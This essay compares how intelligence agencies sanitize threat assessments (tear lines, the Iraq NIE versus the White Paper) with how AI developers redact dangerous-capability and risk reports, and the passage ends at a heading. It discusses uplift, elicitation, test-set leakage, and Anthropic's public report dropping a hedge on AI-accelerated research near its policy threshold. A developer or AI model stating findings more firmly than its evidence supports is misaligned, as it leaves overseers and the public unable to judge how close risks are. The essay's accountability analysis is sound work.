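# Publishing sanitized findings on dangerous AI capabilities: lessons from declassified threat assessments

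## What a sanitized assessment is and how one is made

A sanitized assessment is a version of a restricted assessment made by removing or rewording whatever may not be released. Intelligence agencies have long produced them about foreign weapons, and biosecurity bodies about dangerous biological research. AI companies now face the same task when they report whether one of their models could help someone build a weapon, break into computer systems or speed up AI research. In each case, a small group knows the full findings, while a much larger group has to rely on the sanitized version and usually cannot compare the two.

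In government, the restricted original is a threat assessment, which is a judgment, based partly on secret evidence, of what an adversary could do and how likely it is to do it. One example would be a paper on whether a certain country could build a nuclear weapon within five years. The most formal American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question. The CIA's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms and Definitions* describes it as an estimate of the capabilities, vulnerabilities and probable actions of foreign nations, structured to show where the agencies disagree. An estimate opens with a summary called the key judgments, which is often the only part the public sees.

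The counterpart in AI is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators might, for instance, ask two groups of people without scientific training to plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. One group uses the model, the other uses only web search, and experts grade both sets of plans. Unlike an intelligence agency, which assesses somebody else's capabilities, a developer that evaluates its own model is assessing a product it wants to sell.

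### Two aims in tension

Whoever writes the public version has two conflicting aims. The first is to give no uplift, meaning no added ability to cause harm beyond what readers already had. The second is to let the public hold the author to account, which requires showing what the author concluded, how firmly, and on what kind of evidence. President Barack Obama acknowledged both secrecy and public knowledge as priorities in the opening of *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the US rules for classified information. Federal classification regulations were still based on that order in August 2026, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of Part* shows. According to the National Intelligence University's *Strengthening Private Sector Security To Enhance Public Safety* (2024), declassification also builds trust in intelligence authorities, informs decisions and supports research.

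The aims conflict because the details that let an outsider check a finding are often the ones an attacker wants. Suppose evaluators find that a model corrected a novice's mistake at one stage of a laboratory procedure. Publishing the stage, the mistake and the correction would let readers judge how serious the finding is, but it would also give an attacker the correction. Other details help a critic a good deal and an attacker little, such as how many people took part, who ran the test, what result would have caused alarm, and whether the assessors disagreed.

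William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, proposed releasing what the public needs for political decisions and withholding technical detail that it does not need. In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024), who once chaired the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, doubts that this line would hold for long, because the few people who know the secrets would be tempted to count doubtful cases as technical detail. Klein's concern is that authors may withhold material to hide a failure, which has nothing to do with preventing harm. The White House order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, but a reader who sees a blacked-out paragraph cannot tell why it was withheld.

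### From the restricted text to the public one

In the US system, the work of making a sanitized assessment begins when an analyst writes the restricted text, before anyone has planned a public version. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Original classification*, the analyst puts a symbol in front of each portion of the document, usually a paragraph but also each title, table, chart or bullet point. The symbols are (TS) for Top Secret, (S) for Secret, (C) for Confidential and (U) for Unclassified. The classified levels depend on how much damage to national security officials would expect from a leak: exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret, serious damage for Secret, and identifiable damage for Confidential. The whole document takes the level of its most sensitive portion, so a single Top Secret paragraph makes a hundred otherwise unclassified pages Top Secret, but a reviewer can still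 use the portion marks to find the unclassified pages.

Analysts can make the later work easier. Under the White House order, they should move the secret part of a document into a separate addendum, if practicable, when that part is small. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, also tells them to use the least secret information available when they have similar and equally credible information at several levels of secrecy (Intelligence Community Directive 208, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, 2017).

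Next, the office that wants to release the text must ask the agencies that supplied the information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting and Definitions* defines an agency's "equity" in a document as information that the agency classified or controls. The power to declassify belongs mainly to the official who first classified the information, that person's successor or supervisor, or someone with written authority from the same agency. The Director of National Intelligence can also order the release of information about intelligence sources and methods after consulting the originating agency. In exceptional cases, an agency head may release information that still qualifies as secret if the public interest outweighs the damage, but nobody can enforce that exception in court.

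An assessment that draws on six agencies may need all six to agree to its release. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lauren Harper describes the CIA overruling State Department decisions to release documents, and historical records stalling for decades as agencies refer them to one another.

Once the permissions are in hand, the author can separate out a releasable part, which intelligence officers call a tear line. The name comes from the idea that a reader can tear that part off, "literally or figuratively", and pass it on, as the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents* explains. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 209, ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, which dates from 2012. A tear line must give the substance of the more restricted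 report, and agree with its facts and judgments, without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. Authors may leave out eight kinds of material, including:

- details that identify a source;
- counterintelligence and covert action;
- information that a foreign government supplied under restrictions;
- anything that a court has ordered them not to spread.

Someone who needs a tear line may request one and propose its wording, but the originating agency must approve the words. The agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours for an urgent one. If it refuses, it must give a reason, and the requester can appeal. For raw reports of threats inside the United States, the tear line must also include a label for the credibility of the source, such as "undetermined" or "potentially credible". This rule matters for any sanitized text because it lets readers know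 how far to trust a report without revealing who made it.

Many tear lines go to police forces, emergency services or other governments rather than to the public, and some remain classified at a lower level. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence exempts National Intelligence Estimates from the rule that certain threat reports must carry a tear line from the start, although recipients may ask for one. A public version of an estimate therefore tends to need a separate decision.

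Cutting is often not enough, because one sentence can contain both a judgment and its source. Suppose a restricted text reads: "We judge with moderate confidence, from a call between two engineers at the northern plant, that the country will probably test the missile this autumn." The writer deletes the phrase about the call and keeps the rest: "We judge with moderate confidence that the country will probably test the missile this autumn." "Probably" expresses how likely the test is, while "moderate confidence" is a confidence level, which expresses how good the evidence is.

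ODNI's Directive 208 requires the classified and sanitized versions to match in their facts, judgments, confidence levels and language of probability. "The country will test the missile this autumn" would protect the engineers equally well, but it would break the rule because it leaves out the probability and the confidence level. Even a faithful sanitized version doesn't give the reader the grounds for that confidence.

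In the final review, someone checks that the finished text contains nothing classified, and the agency marks any declassified record to show its new status. Klein would also have agencies test a proposed release as an attacker might, by running large language models on it to see whether they can infer the missing passages.

### Redacting, declassifying and summarizing

"Releasing" an assessment can mean several different operations, and what the reader gets depends on which one is used. Declassifying information changes its status from classified to unclassified by an authorized decision, and the text can stay the same. Redaction visibly removes a passage, typically by covering it with a black box, and the agency releases the rest. Sanitizing includes rewording as well as removal, so a reader may not notice where the text has changed. A public summary is a new document, and its author chooses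 what to include as well as what to leave out. One assessment can appear in several of these forms. For the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, the National Security Archive (2004) lists a separate unclassified paper, an extract and a copy with most pages blank.

Klein compares the forms by how much the public would trust them and how much they reveal to an adversary. Black boxes let the public see the original document and how much of it is missing. But an adversary can try to work out the missing text from the surrounding sentences and the length of each box, which can sometimes be measured to the number of characters. Two Canadian oversight bodies instead replace a secret passage with a general description in square brackets, such as "[*specific activity*]". This hides the length, but readers no longer have the original wording and must trust whoever wrote the description.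 Klein therefore wants the body that wrote the report to draft the bracketed words, with the reviewing agency checking only that they are unclassified. A summary reveals the least to an adversary but, in Klein's view, would inspire little trust.

The Code of Federal Regulations defines redaction as removing information so that nobody can recover it by "any reasonably known technique or analysis". Reviewers developed their habits with human readers in mind. If a language model can guess the hidden words from their context, a blacked-out passage that met this standard when an agency published the document may fail it a few years later, and the agency cannot recall the document. Language models have become far more capable since Klein wrote in August 2024.

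Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, the US government may give a criminal defendant a summary in place of secret evidence if a judge finds that it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability" to mount a defense. This test is useful because it depends on what the reader can still do with the text rather than on how much of the text remains. A public assessment could be tested the same way, by asking whether a legislator or a rival scientist can still challenge its conclusion, but there is normally no judge to decide whether it passes.

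### The mosaic problem

A reviewer can clear every paragraph correctly and still release a secret, because harmless pieces may reveal it when combined. Suppose a public assessment attributes a finding to a person with knowledge of a ministry's planning committee. The committee has eleven members, so this does little to identify the source. Months later, another release mentions that the source attended the meeting of 3 May, and an old newspaper photograph of that meeting shows four members. A third document, on a different subject, says the source moved abroad in June, and only one of the four did. Each item might pass a careful review by someone who had not seen the others.

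Lawyers use the term "mosaic theory" for the idea that items of information with little or no use alone gain significance in combination. David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) was the first detailed study of it, and the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”* presents the theory as a basic precept of intelligence gathering. Senior Circuit Judge Williams recalled in a court opinion that in 1982 William Webster, then the FBI's director, described the bureau's test of the idea, called "Operation Mosaic", which involved seemingly innocuous information from Freedom of Information Act releases. The White House order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association that the separate items do not reveal and that itself meets the standards for secrecy.

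Few people dispute the mosaic theory as a description, but it causes problems when an agency uses it as a reason to withhold information. *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) draws this distinction. Almost any fact could be the missing piece of some mosaic, and the agency can decline to identify the other pieces by saying they are secret too. Pozen considers the theory essentially valid but finds that agencies have applied it in unfalsifiable and overbroad ways, and wants courts to scrutinize such claims more closely.

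The mosaic theory can be stretched to justify cutting even minor details. In PBS's *Inside the CIA's Redaction Process*, Glenn Carle, a former CIA officer whose memoir went through the agency's review, names the theory as one of two rationales for the agency's editing. He recalls that reviewers cut the observation that a prisoner was middle-aged. The man's age could conceivably have mattered as part of a mosaic, but Carle thinks the reviewers did not want readers to see the prisoner as a human being.

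The compilation rule is narrower than this practice, since an official who applies it properly must be able to describe both the association and the damage. A reviewer with access to the secret material can then check that description. But language models increase the underlying risk because they can compare far more documents than a team of analysts can. Klein singles out the case in which an adversary holds two versions of one document, one more heavily redacted than the other. Comparing them shows what the reviewers chose to hide, and an adversary can train a model on such pairs to guess at other redactions.

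### Information hazards and uplift

Sources and methods are not the only reason for withholding. Some findings are dangerous in themselves, whoever discovered them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary: an information hazard, for Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Harm from false information falls outside the definition. Bostrom sorts the hazards in two ways, first by how the information travels and then by the kind of harm that results. There are six modes of travel:

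| Hazard | What spreads | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen |
| Idea | A general concept, without the details | Using a fission reaction to make a bomb |
| Attention | A pointer to something already known | Public concern with viral attacks, which marks viruses as promising weapons |
| Template | An example that others can imitate | A bad role model |
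| Signaling | Evidence about the sender | A scholar's work on a topic popular with crackpots |
| Evocation | The effect of a manner of telling | A vivid description in place of dry prose |

The typology sorts hazards into six groups by the harm they cause: adversarial risks, risks to social organization and markets, risks of irrationality and error, risks to valuable states and activities, risks from information technology, and risks from development. Two kinds of adversarial risk often arise when assessments are published. In an enemy hazard, an opponent grows stronger by obtaining the information. In an intellectual property hazard, a firm's competitive position weakens because another firm has obtained its knowledge.

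An attention hazard is the easiest hazard to overlook, because the publication contains no instructions for causing harm. Bostrom explains that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm for the ones most likely to work, and a list of the defender's worst fears shortens that search. Suppose a developer announces, without further detail, that its model failed every chemistry test but did alarmingly well in one branch of biology. A would-be attacker now knows where to begin, even if the underlying facts were already public.

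Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable. A conspicuous blacked-out passage in a biology chapter could have that effect. His typology lists what could go wrong but does not weigh these hazards against the benefits of openness, so it cannot settle by itself whether to publish.

For that an author needs some idea of size, which is where uplift comes in. Uplift is a difference, and it has no value until somebody fixes a baseline:

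uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

If 25 percent of novices complete a test task with a new model and 10 percent complete it with a web search, the uplift over web search is 15 percentage points. The uplift would be 23 points over a group with no internet access if 2 percent of that group succeeded, and 3 points over a group using an older, already public model if 22 percent succeeded. The new model's score is the same in each case, so a public claim of "little uplift" is ambiguous unless the author states the comparison.

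The uplift from a published page is likewise what readers can do after reading it, minus what they could have done with everything else in print. A paragraph of textbook chemistry may add almost no uplift. But public information can still add uplift by creating an attention hazard, because a fact that anyone could in principle have found is more useful to an attacker once somebody has picked it out from many others. Proposals for reporting tiers for AI-biology tests therefore have to consider more than step-by-step instructions.

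### The same work at an AI developer

AI developers publish their test results mainly in a model report (also called a system card or model card), which accompanies a model and describes its tests and risks. Many compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or take other action. A developer may also write a risk report, a periodic argument about how much risk its models pose, and may publish a redacted version while keeping the full text private.

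The steps resemble those in government. Staff decide which passages are sensitive and consult whoever supplied restricted material, such as a contractor that wrote the test questions or a government body that ran some of the tests. They then cut or reword the sensitive passages, and someone reviews the result. To make up for what readers cannot see, the developer may obtain a third-party attestation, a public statement by an outside body that has seen the withheld material and reports whether it supports the published claims.

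What the two kinds of author protect is different:

| | Intelligence agency | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| How the author found out | Human sources, intercepts and other methods | Elicitation techniques, the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out a model's full ability |
| What the author holds | Weapon designs, weaknesses in defenses | Test questions, model answers and grading keys |
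| What others would copy | Military technology | Trade secrets about how the developer builds and trains its models |

Test contents need protection for two reasons. Some questions and answers are hazardous in themselves. Others are harmless, but if they leak into later models' training data, those models may have seen the answers and the test no longer measures ability. Elicitation techniques resemble an agency's methods, except that an outsider with access to the same model can use them at once. An attacker could copy them to get more out of the model, or a competitor to improve a product.

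That last case is an intellectual property hazard rather than an enemy hazard, and the government rules offer developers no precedent for it. US officials may not classify information to restrain competition, but a company may keep a trade secret for that purpose. A blacked-out line in a company's risk report could therefore be there to keep someone from building a weapon or to protect a lead over a rival.

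## How stated uncertainty is lost between the private and public versions

When an editor deletes "we judge" from the front of a sentence, the rest reads as a statement of fact. Unlike a blacked-out line, the deletion doesn't show that anything is missing, so readers without the original can't tell that the sentence was once an opinion. The best-documented case concerns Iraq. On October 1, 2002, the US intelligence agencies finished a classified National Intelligence Estimate on the country's chemical, biological and nuclear programs. Three days later George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, published an unclassified White Paper with almost the same key judgments and layout. Congress was to vote on the use of force a week after that.

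### The estimate beside the White Paper

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) contains the fullest comparison of the two texts. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller had made a shorter one a few months earlier, in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), from the parts of the estimate that the government had released by then. The main changes were these (BW and CW stand for biological and chemical warfare):

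| Subject | Classified estimate | White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in general | "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" | "Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" |
| Concealment | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents", for use "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
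| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of" four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents, probably including" the same four |
| Chemical stocks | "Although we have little specific information" on the stockpile, Saddam "probably has stocked at least 100 metric tons" and possibly 500 | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons of CW agents" |
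| Aluminum tubes | Most agencies see "compelling evidence" of a uranium enrichment effort; the Department of Energy thinks the tubes "probably are not part of the program" | "Most intelligence specialists" think the tubes are for enrichment, "but some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
| Drones | "Probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", with a dissenting Air Force footnote | "Most analysts" believe this; no footnote |

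The words "we judge" and "we assess" show readers that analysts inferred a claim from incomplete evidence. Mathews and Miller counted five findings that lost these words in the public version. The public sentence on chemical stocks, which gave "a few hundred metric tons," also left out that the agencies had little evidence about the stocks and thought 100 tons possible.

The drafters kept "probably" in that sentence, as they kept most of the words for how likely something was. They still wrote that Iraq would "probably" have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked, and in the sentence on chemical production they even added a "probably" to the list of agents. But they cut nearly everything the agencies had written about the quality of their evidence. The Carnegie Endowment comparison shows that, besides the phrases in the table, they removed a box of confidence levels and the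 sentence "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD program". Leaving some hedges in place may have made matters worse, because a reader who sees "probably" in one sentence will take the next sentence, which lacks it, as settled.

Dissent also became harder to see in the public White Paper. Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which could serve as rotors in the centrifuges that enrich uranium or as parts of ordinary rockets. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau believed they probably were not. These were the four agencies that analyzed the question using every kind of intelligence, and they split evenly. The classified estimate's phrase "most agencies" was accurate only because the drafters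 also counted two agencies that mainly collect signals and imagery. The White Paper replaced "agencies" with "specialists" and named none of the agencies, so a reader might have thought that only a few individuals disagreed, rather than whole agencies, including the best qualified one.

The public version left out the dissent on drones entirely. The Air Force's intelligence director had written that the small size of the new Iraqi aircraft strongly suggested that its main role was reconnaissance. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that Air Force intelligence had primary responsibility for technical analysis of such aircraft.

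The classified estimate said Iraq would probably attempt attacks on American soil if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge. The agencies thought Baghdad appeared to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being, and they had low confidence in their ability to predict when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons. The White Paper omitted all of this, and the phrase about the homeland was added to its sentence on biological agents with no condition attached. Senate staff asked Tenet and Stu Cohen, the acting chairman of the council that produced the estimate, who had inserted those words. Neither knew, according to an aide quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

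Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, told the same newspaper that the changes "broke all in one direction". That is nearly true of the caveats but not of the text as a whole, because Mathews and Miller also list alarming claims that the White Paper left out, including that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents and had added much of its chemical stock in the previous year. The White Paper therefore made somewhat fewer accusations than the classified version, but stated those it kept with much greater certainty.

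The committee concluded that the agencies had "misrepresented their judgments to the public" by leaving the caveats out of the White Paper. It also concluded that omitting the names of the dissenting agencies gave readers an incomplete picture of the debate, and that the sentence on biological weapons conveyed a level of threat to the US homeland that was inconsistent with the classified estimate.

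### The reasons officials gave

The White Paper's history partly explains this. In May 2002, after a White House meeting, the CIA's deputy director requested a public paper on Iraq's weapons, four months before senators asked for the classified estimate. The historian John Prados emphasizes this order of events in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, because a July 2002 draft of the White Paper predates the estimate it was supposed to summarize.

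The national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, who oversaw the drafting, did not know in May whose name the paper would carry. He reasoned that "we" would refer to nobody if the paper came out as a statement by the whole US government, so he told the drafter to avoid phrases such as "we believe". By the time his staff decided that the draft needed a proper set of key judgments, work on the classified estimate was under way, so the council's staff took the judgments from the estimate and removed the "we". The officer told the Senate committee that he had recommended the change purely for style. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that everything beneath it was an assessment.

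A rule against "we" is a believable explanation for the missing caveats, but the drafters could have dropped the pronoun and kept the doubt by writing "analysts judge that" or "the evidence suggests". The agencies had done this in a February 1998 white paper on Iraq, which used "we" only once but was full of phrases such as "Iraq could" and "Iraq has apparently". The rule also doesn't explain why the drafters didn't write "there is little specific information" about the chemical stocks.

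Officials gave a security reason for not naming the dissenting agencies. They said the council does not describe disagreements between agencies in unclassified papers because doing so could give the other country a cover story. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it could offer that explanation to the world even if it was false. The concern is reasonable in general but fits this case badly, because the White Paper did disclose that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. It withheld only the names of the agencies that thought so, which American readers most needed in order to weigh the disagreement.

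The best reasons were for omitting the section on when Saddam would use his weapons. That subject was outside the White Paper's original scope, and another intelligence officer thought that publishing low-confidence guesses would amount to "telling Saddam what we think he is thinking". This was a real information hazard, because an adversary can exploit knowing how his opponent expects him to behave. But it was a reason to leave the subject out entirely, and the White Paper still included the phrase about the homeland. The public therefore saw the frightening part of the judgment without the part that limited it.

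*Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the committee found no evidence that administration officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments, although three Democratic senators wrote separately that officials had created pressure through their public statements and repeated requests for revision. The edits required little pressure. A style rule, a habit of not naming dissenters and a decision about scope can each seem harmless to the person who applies it, but together they can make the public version much firmer than the document everyone had agreed on.

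### The British dossier

The British government published its own dossier on Iraq's weapons on September 24, 2002, ten days before the White Paper. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the government's agreed intelligence assessments, endorsed the text. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons.

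The committee had been less certain in private. In March 2002 it had called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy", and in August it had written that it knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998. The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), an official inquiry led by Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, compared these assessments with the dossier. It found that warnings about the limited intelligence had not been carried over into the dossier, and called this a serious weakness. It concluded that the dossier's judgments went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, though not beyond them, and that the language may have led readers to believe the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was.

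The American drafter removed "we" because nobody knew who the author would be. In Britain, by contrast, readers knew that the intelligence committee had endorsed the dossier, and the committee's reputation made the text more persuasive than the evidence justified.

The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraq could deploy some of its chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order to use them. The intelligence was believed to concern battlefield munitions, such as shells that troops could move from a forward depot to their guns. The dossier did not explain this, and some newspapers took the claim to mean that Iraq could strike British bases in Cyprus in that time. Adding "probably" would not have helped much, because readers needed to know the kind of weapon. The Butler Review concluded that the Joint Intelligence Committee should not have included the claim in either its classified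 assessment or the dossier without stating what it was believed to refer to.

The classified assessment had the same gap, so even a faithful public version would have repeated it. Officials who read the assessment could ask the committee what it meant, but public readers could not. A gap that does little harm in a restricted paper can therefore do a lot in a public one, and an editor who only checks that the two texts match will not find it.

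### Wrong judgments and overstated ones

The PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reports that searchers had found no chemical or biological weapons in Iraq by July 2004, when the Senate committee published its findings. The classified judgments were wrong, and the public text also made them sound more certain than they were. These two errors had different causes, but the failure to find weapons makes them easy to confuse.

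Copying the estimate word for word would have corrected the White Paper's overstatement, but Americans would still have read that Iraq probably held at least 100 tons of chemical agents. They would also have learned that the agencies had little specific information about the stockpile, and a legislator who knew that could have asked what the figure was based on. John McLaughlin, then acting director of central intelligence, conceded in July 2004 that the estimate's key judgments had not been properly qualified. He argued that anyone who read the whole document would still find "ample material for serious debate", but the public did not have the whole document.

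McLaughlin's concession also shows that uncertainty was being lost before anyone edited the public version. According to Kerr, the Senate committee found that the flat statement "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" in the classified key judgments overstated both what the agencies knew and what their analysts believed. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the committee that the sentence did not reflect the body of the estimate as accurately as it could have and should have begun with "we assess". A colleague who worked on nuclear matters regretted that a line about Iraq vigorously pursuing uranium from Africa had no caveat. A State Department analyst was especially worried about the key judgments because many readers read no further.

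So the body of the estimate expressed fewer doubts than the raw reports, the key judgments fewer than the body, and the White Paper fewer still. Several analysts blamed haste, since the agencies had written the estimate in about three weeks when such papers normally take months. The committee accepted that more time might have corrected minor inaccuracies but did not think it would have fixed the fundamental flaws. Politicians' statements were a further stage. In its 2008 report, the committee found that several of the administration's claims about Iraq's weapons had lacked support even in the intelligence available at the time, as Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* describes.

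Investigators can check whether a judgment was wrong by comparing it with the evidence and later events, but to check whether a public text overstated that judgment, they need to compare the public text with the private one, regardless of what happened later. If troops had found 300 tons of nerve agent in Baghdad, the White Paper would have turned out to be right, but it would still have misreported what the agencies knew.

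### Likelihood and confidence after Iraq

The US agencies' main repair is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. It requires analysts to explain the uncertainty in their major judgments, to describe the quality of their sources, and to distinguish what the intelligence shows from what they assume or infer. For likelihood, it gives them a fixed vocabulary:

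| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The numbers address a problem much older than the Iraq estimate, which is that people can agree on a phrase while meaning different odds by it. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates in the 1950s, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that his board had once agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

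The likelihood of an event is different from an analyst's confidence in the judgment. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Analysts must therefore split "We judge with moderate confidence that the country will probably test the missile" into two sentences: "The country will probably test the missile. We have moderate confidence in this judgment."

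Under these rules, the sentence on Iraq's chemical stocks might read: "Iraq probably has at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have little specific information on the stockpile." On the directive's scale, "probably" leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that the stock was smaller or did not exist, which few readers would have inferred from the White Paper.

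The drawback of giving the confidence level its own sentence is that an editor can delete that sentence without disrupting the prose around it. Directive 208 guards against this by requiring the two versions to match. Neither directive can make an analyst's "probably" correct. Both address overstatement, but they help with wrong judgments only to the extent that analysts who must describe their sources may notice how weak those sources are.

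### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

No such directive binds AI developers. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a redacted risk report and kept a fuller private version. One section covered how fast AI was accelerating the company's own research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could leave less time to check each new one.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) presented this to investors as a belief that the work was not yet moving twice as fast. A factor of two also appears in the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. To meet that threshold, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company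 must observe or expect its models' abilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI is the reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the company's threshold for automated AI research among its changes.

Anthropic expressed more uncertainty in the private version, which it had shared with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly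 two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study, gives a figure of about two, but a rate nearer 1.3 or three would not have surprised the evaluators. With that much uncertainty, an estimate just below a threshold is only weak evidence that the true value is below it. Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic privately saw a 30 percent chance that the real factor was two or more. On the intelligence agencies' scale, it could then have written that its research was "probably not yet" twice as fast, but the published sentence did not include "probably".

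In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, presumably the one for dramatic acceleration. These views are compatible because a warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. A reader of the public report could accept that the risk was low without realizing how close the company might be to the point at which its own policy called for a response.

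In an earlier review of the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found a smaller, related error. The company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticized the survey's small sample, in which a single answer could make a difference. There, too, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this and relied partly on evidence that had appeared since.

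Anthropic's public response dealt more with METR's wider study of the company's research speed than with the wording of the August report. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. McCandlish's statement is closer to the private version than to the public one. In a securities filing in early November, quoted by Cotra, the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

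### How far the parallel goes

In both cases, the private version included a doubt, and the public version made the same claim without it. Publishing the doubt would have revealed little. The words "we judge" would not have exposed a source in Baghdad. A rival company would have learned hardly anything more from "probably not yet by a factor of 2" than from "not yet by a factor of 2". A developer may have commercial reasons to withhold its exact estimate and the data behind it, but those are not reasons to leave out the word "probably".

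The White Paper made Iraq sound more dangerous than the agencies could show, and the administration cited it in arguing for war. Anthropic's sentence, by contrast, made the acceleration of its research sound more safely below the threshold than the company privately believed, and the company sells the models in question. The wording suited the publisher in both cases, although neither record proves that anyone chose it for that reason. Anthropic also left out a hedge that would have helped it, its view that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. A reviewer who learned from the Iraq inquiries to look only for exaggerated danger would miss a case like Anthropic's.

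The two cases also differ greatly in scale. The Iraq edits affected a whole set of key judgments and removed expert agencies' objections, while the known discrepancy in Anthropic's section is limited to one sentence, which may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. The Senate committee found that most of the Iraq estimate's major judgments were overstated or unsupported. METR, by contrast, endorsed Anthropic's main conclusion about risk, and nothing made public since shows that the private estimate was badly wrong.

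Outsiders are also less able to judge the newer case. Senate staff obtained tens of thousands of pages, interviewed more than 200 people and could print the two Iraq texts side by side. METR read Anthropic's private report by agreement with the company, which had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Everyone else has the public report and a few phrases from the private one.

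## Reducing an assessment to a rating or a threshold

Many bodies publish only a place in a ranking, a cell in a grid, or a statement that something is above or below a threshold. This gives readers less to dispute than a sentence stripped of its caveats. Officials who divide a budget among dozens of dangers need to compare them, and few have time to read dozens of analyses. A rating also suits the author of a secret assessment, because it reveals much less than the reasoning behind it. But two very different analyses can produce the same rating, and readers can't tell from the rating which one did.

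### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

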